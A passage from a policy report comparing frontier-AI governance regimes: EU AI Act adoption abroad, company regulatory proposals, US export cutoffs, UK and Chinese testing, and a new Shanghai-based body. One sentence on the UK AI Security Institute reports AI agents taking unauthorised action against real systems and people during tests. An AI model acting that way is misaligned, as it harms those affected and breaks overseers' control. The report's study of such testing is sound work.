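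The sandbox result gives the argument limited support because regulators choose which companies to admit and may pick promising ones. A sandbox also gives companies early contact with officials and often some relief from the normal rules, so its success is little evidence of how adding new duties would affect innovation. The environmental evidence is more relevant. It favours rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, much as the EU's code of practice lets developers design their own risk tiers.

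So far, the evidence on AI doesn't support the broad claim that oversight by itself builds trust and makes businesses keener to adopt the technology. The App Association found less use in Europe than in America, although other differences, such as the cost of capital, could hide a positive effect. The argument about liability is untested, because the AI Act sets fines for developers but doesn't settle when a business harmed by a model can claim compensation.

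The narrower claim that clear rules help has better support. GovAI found that delays in Europe became rarer over time, and suggests this may be partly because regulators had explained how data-protection law applied to language models. Companies were also maturing and had more reason to sell everywhere, so clearer rules can't be the whole explanation. Clarifying rules would still be an improvement with little downside, since regulators can explain a rule without weakening it.

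### What the leading companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five most vocal American developers all now want some role for government. They disagree most about who should decide when a model is released.

| Company | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test frontier models and block a dangerous release |
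| OpenAI | CAISI as the central testing body, with no position on whether it could block a release |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers certify their own models |
| Microsoft | A regulator that licenses powerful models and the data centres that train them (a 2023 proposal) |
| Meta | No review before release; developers would share partly trained models and staff with the government during training |

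Each company would probably do well under its own proposal. Anthropic already spends heavily on safety testing, so a rule requiring competitors to do the same would cost it relatively little. A formal agency would also protect it from another overnight letter. OpenAI complained about the improvised review of GPT-5.6 and would gain from a single, predictable testing body. Google's plan would leave the release date largely to the developer, and auditors would first check whether the developer had followed its own process.

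Licensing data centres would burden smaller cloud companies more than Microsoft, which rents them out. Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead, and such a delay would also reduce Meta's sales.

Commercial interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. Meta's idea of sharing models during training, for example, could give officials more time to find dangers without delaying a launch. But the companies making these proposals can afford auditors, lawyers and offices in Washington. Cohere, a smaller developer, is among the competitors that have pushed back against the proposals. CERRE, whose study Amazon and Microsoft supported, warns that when a few powerful companies dominate, they can pay for very expensive research but tend to pursue the same ideas. A licence that only those companies could obtain would further narrow the range of ideas pursued.

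A company's request is most credible when granting it would disadvantage that company. For example, Anthropic supports a lower computing threshold, which may affect it more than most of its rivals.

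## Why each regime is hard to adopt elsewhere

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) finds that, of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, only the European Union and South Korea had a binding, economy-wide requirement in force by the end of July 2026 for developers of general-purpose models to assess large-scale risks. Many other governments have drafted bills, issued guidance or opened testing institutes, but none is known to operate anything like American conditional access or Chinese chatbot registration.

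A regime can spread without other governments copying its law. Companies may apply one country's rules to their products everywhere, because separate versions would cost more. A country may also come to depend on foreign models, chips and training, and accept the terms that come with them. The EU has hoped that governments would copy its law and that companies would follow it worldwide, while American and Chinese influence comes mostly from other countries' dependence on what they supply.

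### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article to describe the EU's ability to regulate world markets without other governments' agreement. A company that has to follow a strict European rule often finds it cheapest to follow the same rule everywhere. It then has a reason to ask its own government to impose the rule on its competitors too. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

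In Bradford's account, companies apply EU rules worldwide when five conditions hold. The market must be too big to abandon, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, so that a product meeting them is legal elsewhere. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving. Making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive.

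The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers, and the leading American developers clearly want to sell to them. Most of these developers have signed the code of practice, and GovAI found that they delay or withhold few of their releases in the EU. The EU therefore meets the condition on market size.

Enforcement is more doubtful. The Commission has strong legal powers but few evaluators, and it isn't known to have fined any developer under the Act. A company that doubts the Commission would notice a breach has little reason to change what it does worldwide.

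The EU's rules are strict enough. Its duties on frontier developers cover more dangers than the American order does and carry much larger fines than California's law. China is stricter about political content, but that doesn't weaken the EU's influence on safety testing.

Developers can't avoid the Act by moving, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU, but they can launch there late or not at all. Bradford's theory also assumes that the company decides whether to serve Europe, but in June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic.

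The last condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI rules are easier to split by market than privacy rules. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their personal data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same trained model everywhere while giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much.

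Each is right about some duties. A developer can't protect only the European copy of its weights from theft, and a test that finds a dangerous ability is informative wherever people use the model. But a developer can switch on a filter that blocks hacking requests in one country and leave it off in another. It sends incident reports and model reports only to the authorities named in the law.

The Act therefore probably improves testing and security somewhat worldwide, but it doesn't give a regulator in Nairobi the report that the AI Office receives. The improvement in testing is also hard to attribute to the EU alone, because many of the same companies had promised safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires the largest developers to publish them.

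### Who has copied the AI Act

"Europe's ambitious AI rules are inspiring few others", according to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. The record of five countries often named as followers is mixed:

| Country | What happened | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed a framework law in December 2024 and a decree in 2026 | Yes, above a computing threshold |
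| Brazil | The Senate passed a risk-based bill in late 2024; the lower house hasn't | Only in the bill |
| Canada | A bill of 2022 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 | None in law; a voluntary code |
| Vietnam | Passed a law in December 2025 that grades AI systems by risk | Outside the study by Schwab and colleagues |
| Peru | Passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's | None found |

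South Korea came closest, but it lowered the penalties. According to CEPA, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review, but outside certification is optional. The law is also tied to tax breaks and research money for Korean companies. It does not require serious incidents to be reported, though officials were consulting on a further rule for high-performance AI in the summer of 2026.

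Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the Korean law goes. In their summary, they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations, but in their detailed count they include Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. If CEPA is right that certification is optional, the summary is probably closer to the law's practical effect.

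In Brazil the general bill is stuck, but narrower rules have passed. One resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and another covers synthetic material in election campaigns. Canada is instead expanding its testing institute. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the voluntary code has little influence because the main frontier developers haven't signed it.

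Peru shows that copying another regime's text can achieve little. CEPA counted seventeen further AI bills there and reported analysts' warnings that the country lacks the means to enforce the laws it passes. In their mapping, Schwab and colleagues recorded only prohibitions for Peru and found no definition of general-purpose AI, no duty to evaluate such models and no duty to report incidents.

Chile has a bill closely modelled on the AI Act, but academics, companies and civil-society groups opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. Norway is writing the whole Act into its own law, but it already belongs to the European single market. Switzerland is outside the single market and chose narrower changes to existing laws.

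CEPA gives several reasons for the lack of interest. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated text. The EU finished it before international bodies had agreed on much, and it makes companies pay for documents and assessments before they can sell their products. Governments that expect more benefit than harm from AI find this unattractive.

### What the twenty-jurisdiction study found

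Schwab and colleagues give the best evidence on what governments have borrowed, because they read the legal texts provision by provision. Their sample counts the EU, France and Germany separately and includes other countries such as Kenya and Japan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only after a full search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

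They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and 90 relied at least partly on self-assessment.

The study also shows that several governments outside the EU have adopted the AI Act's category of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The Act's category of general-purpose models, the part most relevant to frontier AI, has spread least. No government outside the EU has adopted it by name, although Korea's computing threshold serves a similar purpose.

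Some of the pattern comes from the study's method. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also recorded what the texts require without checking whether anyone complies. Most importantly for a comparison with the United States, they left out defence and national security, so the study wouldn't show whether another government had quietly arranged early access for its intelligence service.

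### What a government copying the Act would lack

Market size affects how much a country can ask. Suppose a country demands its own tests and documents, at about the €1 million per model that The Future Society estimated for the EU, and a developer releases four models a year. If each subscriber pays €20 a month and a tenth of that is profit, the developer needs this many subscribers to cover the cost:

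€4 million ÷ (€20 × 12 × 0.1) ≈ 167,000

A developer would earn far more in Germany than it would spend on complying with a law like the EU's, but perhaps not in Paraguay. Where compliance would cost more than the developer earned, it might block users in the country or ignore the law, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no local office or assets. If the country accepted the reports that the developer had already written for the EU, the extra cost would be close to nothing.

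A government would also need people who can tell whether a report is good. Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. A government could give its institute legal powers with one short statute. Hiring enough people who can test a frontier model is much harder, and even the EU has struggled to.

A less obvious problem is that there is no European standard for general-purpose models yet, so the EU relies on a code of practice. A country that copied only the Act would require providers to reduce systemic risk without giving them an agreed way to show compliance.

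### Why conditional access is hard to copy

American officials could take Fable 5 offline in an afternoon because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments can't do this to any frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues write that such a country must govern models made "by companies it cannot license or tax". France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues place both below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

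A government also needs an export law broad enough to cover a hosted model, and a domestic model to withhold. The US Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic with penalties for serving foreigners. A country that imports its models could only block them at home, which would hurt its own hospitals and banks more than the developer.

The third requirement is an intelligence service that can test a model for advanced hacking skills. The NSA can build a secret benchmark because it employs people who break into computer networks. Britain, France and Israel have agencies with similar skills, but many countries have only a small cyber-defence team that is fully occupied. Even a skilled agency would have to ask the developer for the model if it had no legal power over the developer.

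Apart from the United States, only China clearly has leading developers, export controls and capable security services. Its October draft on AI exports shows that it is starting to use some of the same tools as the United States, although the draft exempts hosted services. Most other governments experience American conditional access as customers.

### How allies reacted in June

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June cut off the European Commission's access to Anthropic's latest models days after it began. Two days later the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The Commission also called the episode further evidence that Europe needs more technology of its own.

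French politicians Gabriel Attal and Jean-Luc Mélenchon were blunter. Attal said that "the AI wars have started", and Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States, according to a commentary published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The commentary points out that the order sorted people by nationality without regard to the threat they posed. A French engineer defending a power grid would have lost access under its terms, even though an American criminal could have kept it.

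Security specialists made a similar complaint. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at the time (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

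The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described the episode as the moment when the "kill switch", a remote cut-off that people had often warned of in the preceding months, became real. The council, which advises the French government, saw the restrictions as a further step after cases such as that of a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. It wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers and governments to reserve computing power for European frontier research. It also warned that running American models in French data centres wouldn't remove the risk.

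The IAPP commentary rejects the term "kill switch". Americans lost access too, customers everywhere kept Anthropic's older models, and the order ended after 18 days. So the order is poor evidence of a plan to cut off Europe, though it strongly suggests that Washington could. A hospital deciding whether to depend on an American model has to consider that possibility as well as Washington's intentions.

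At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give some allies more secure access. The meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

RUSI thinks the restrictions will push other countries towards home-grown and open-weight models. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chile has launched Latam-GPT for Latin America, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these projects began before June. Few are likely to match the best American models soon, but a government can keep using an open-weight model whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

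### Britain's institute without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best example of what a country can do by agreement. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tries to defeat their safeguards and measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do. It helped test Fable 5 before launch. Regulators anywhere can use the account it published in July 2026 of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests, which recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

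But the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A month later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. It isn't clear whether the original decision explains why Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1.

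British access therefore depends on the developer and the US government. A British law could give the institute some power over developers by making testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it couldn't make the US government let a model leave the country. The institute's skill is probably the best protection for its access, since developers and American officials have reason to want findings they might have missed.

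### What Chinese registration depends on

Another country could quickly translate China's standard for testing chatbots, but it would then have to decide which answers to forbid. In China the Communist Party makes that decision, and its officials can change it without justifying themselves to a court or an opposition. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a benchmark from a government think tank that tests models on territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies.

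In a democracy, a party that wrote a list of test questions like China's might lose control of it to its opponents at the next election. Developers and users would also challenge the list in court. A government could drop the political questions and keep those on discrimination, privacy and medical advice, but that would be a consumer-safety test, which doesn't require Party oversight.

Registration also works because China already controls its internet. Websites there need a filing or a licence, app stores remove unregistered services, and officials can block foreign services. In a country where most people use ChatGPT through an ordinary connection, a regulator could refuse to give a service a registration number with little effect.

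Vietnam has more of the foundations for China's system than most countries do. A communist party governs it, and the state licenses social networks. Yet its AI law classifies systems by risk, much as the EU's does. One case can't prove much, but if even Vietnam draws partly on EU law for its legal categories, few other countries are likely to adopt China's registration system in full.

### What China does spread

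Chinese influence spreads through products and services that other countries want. RUSI describes Qwen as the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The University of Turku survey also cites the "Digital Silk Road", under which China offers developing countries digital connections and technical cooperation.

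China and the United States both offer training to people from other countries. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes a vocational institute in Suzhou where trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn about industrial automation and "the Chinese perspective on AI". In Burkina Faso, the United States sponsors courses based on American technology. In October, China published a progress report on its plan for building AI skills abroad, as People's Daily reported in *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

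Wong and Fedasiuk fear that cheap Chinese models will entrench Chinese standards. This is plausible for habits and technical formats, and a model trained to avoid questions about Taiwan may also avoid them when used in Nairobi. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and a ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers is less exposed to a foreign government's decision than one that rents Claude. The ministry will depend more on China if it also needs Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers to run the model.

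### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious effort to shape the rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil sent its minister for public management, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to another Xinhua report.

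The organisation may not legally exist yet. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. No second or third ratification is known. Any state can join without conditions, and the agreement covers only civilian AI.

Its functions are to match members that need technology with members that supply it, build skills, coordinate technical standards and national rules, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions lets it test a model, inspect a company or impose a fine. Companies may contribute money if the governing council approves and the payment doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

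The council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise it needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if only 26 did and nobody abstained, 18 votes would carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding rules, but its members would first have to want them.

Joining the organisation doesn't commit a country to Chinese-style regulation. Brazil and Kenya have both signed, and their parliaments are considering bills that would put duties on AI providers. Brazil's bill would also sort systems by risk. The organisation is more likely to matter through technical standards. If members agree on a format for labels or safety tests that Chinese companies already use, those companies will find it easier to sell in member countries. This is only a possibility for now, because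 the organisation has published no standards.

### Parts that have travelled

Complete regimes have spread poorly, but some of their components now appear in countries that disagree on much else. Labelling is the clearest case. The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content, and the University of Turku survey finds similar proposals in American states. Labelling rules don't require the government to test models or control their developers, and voters of most political views dislike being deceived by fake videos.

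Incident reporting rules have spread more widely than the means to enforce them. The EU, China, California and New York all require some reports. Outside the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, but 19 of them set no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a penalty, and two of those were European. India added AI-assisted attacks to an existing system that gives organisations six hours to report cyber incidents. This avoided the need for a new authority, but a system designed for cyberattacks will miss AI failures that involve no break-in.

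Testing before release has spread through agreements between developers and institutes. The United States and Britain both rely on such agreements, and Japan and Canada also have institutes. The testing methods are fairly easy to share, since a good test for hacking skill measures the same thing in Tokyo as in London, but access to the models is harder to get.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises by companies, including China's Zhipu. The EU's code and California's law later built on the practice. Governments could adopt it easily because developers had already done much of the work.

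Several countries have also made soft rules effective by using power they already had. Japan sets testing requirements for generative AI that the government buys. Financial supervisors in Britain, Israel and the United Arab Emirates issue guidance that banks take seriously because the same supervisors inspect them. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about using AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves. These measures protect people who use AI models, but they don't control how frontier developers train them.

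### A checklist for choosing what to borrow

CERRE recommends that the EU work with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore on a common approach rather than imitate the United States or China. Cooperation would help with several of the problems below, but each government still has to start with what it controls.

1. Does any company train frontier models in the country? If not, leave out rules that depend on ordering a developer to delay a release. Ask for a testing agreement, and offer skilled testers in return.
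2. How much would a developer lose by leaving? In a small market, accept the safety reports written for the EU or California, and ask only for what is missing, such as tests in the local language.
3. Who will read those reports? Hire the evaluators, or arrange to share another country's, before the duty to report begins.
4. Do the technical standards exist? If the law relies on a standard that nobody has finished, don't fix the date on which companies must comply.
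5. Which regulator can already punish the businesses that use AI? Put incident reporting there first. Specify what to report, to whom, by when and what happens to a company that doesn't.
6. What does the government buy? It can require testing and incident reports in its own contracts without waiting for a new law.
7. Would the rule be acceptable in an opponent's hands? Apply this test above all to powers over what a chatbot may say, and give companies a right of appeal.
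8. What would stop working if a foreign government cut off a model tonight? Hospitals, banks and power companies should have a second supplier, or an open model that they have already tested on their own servers.
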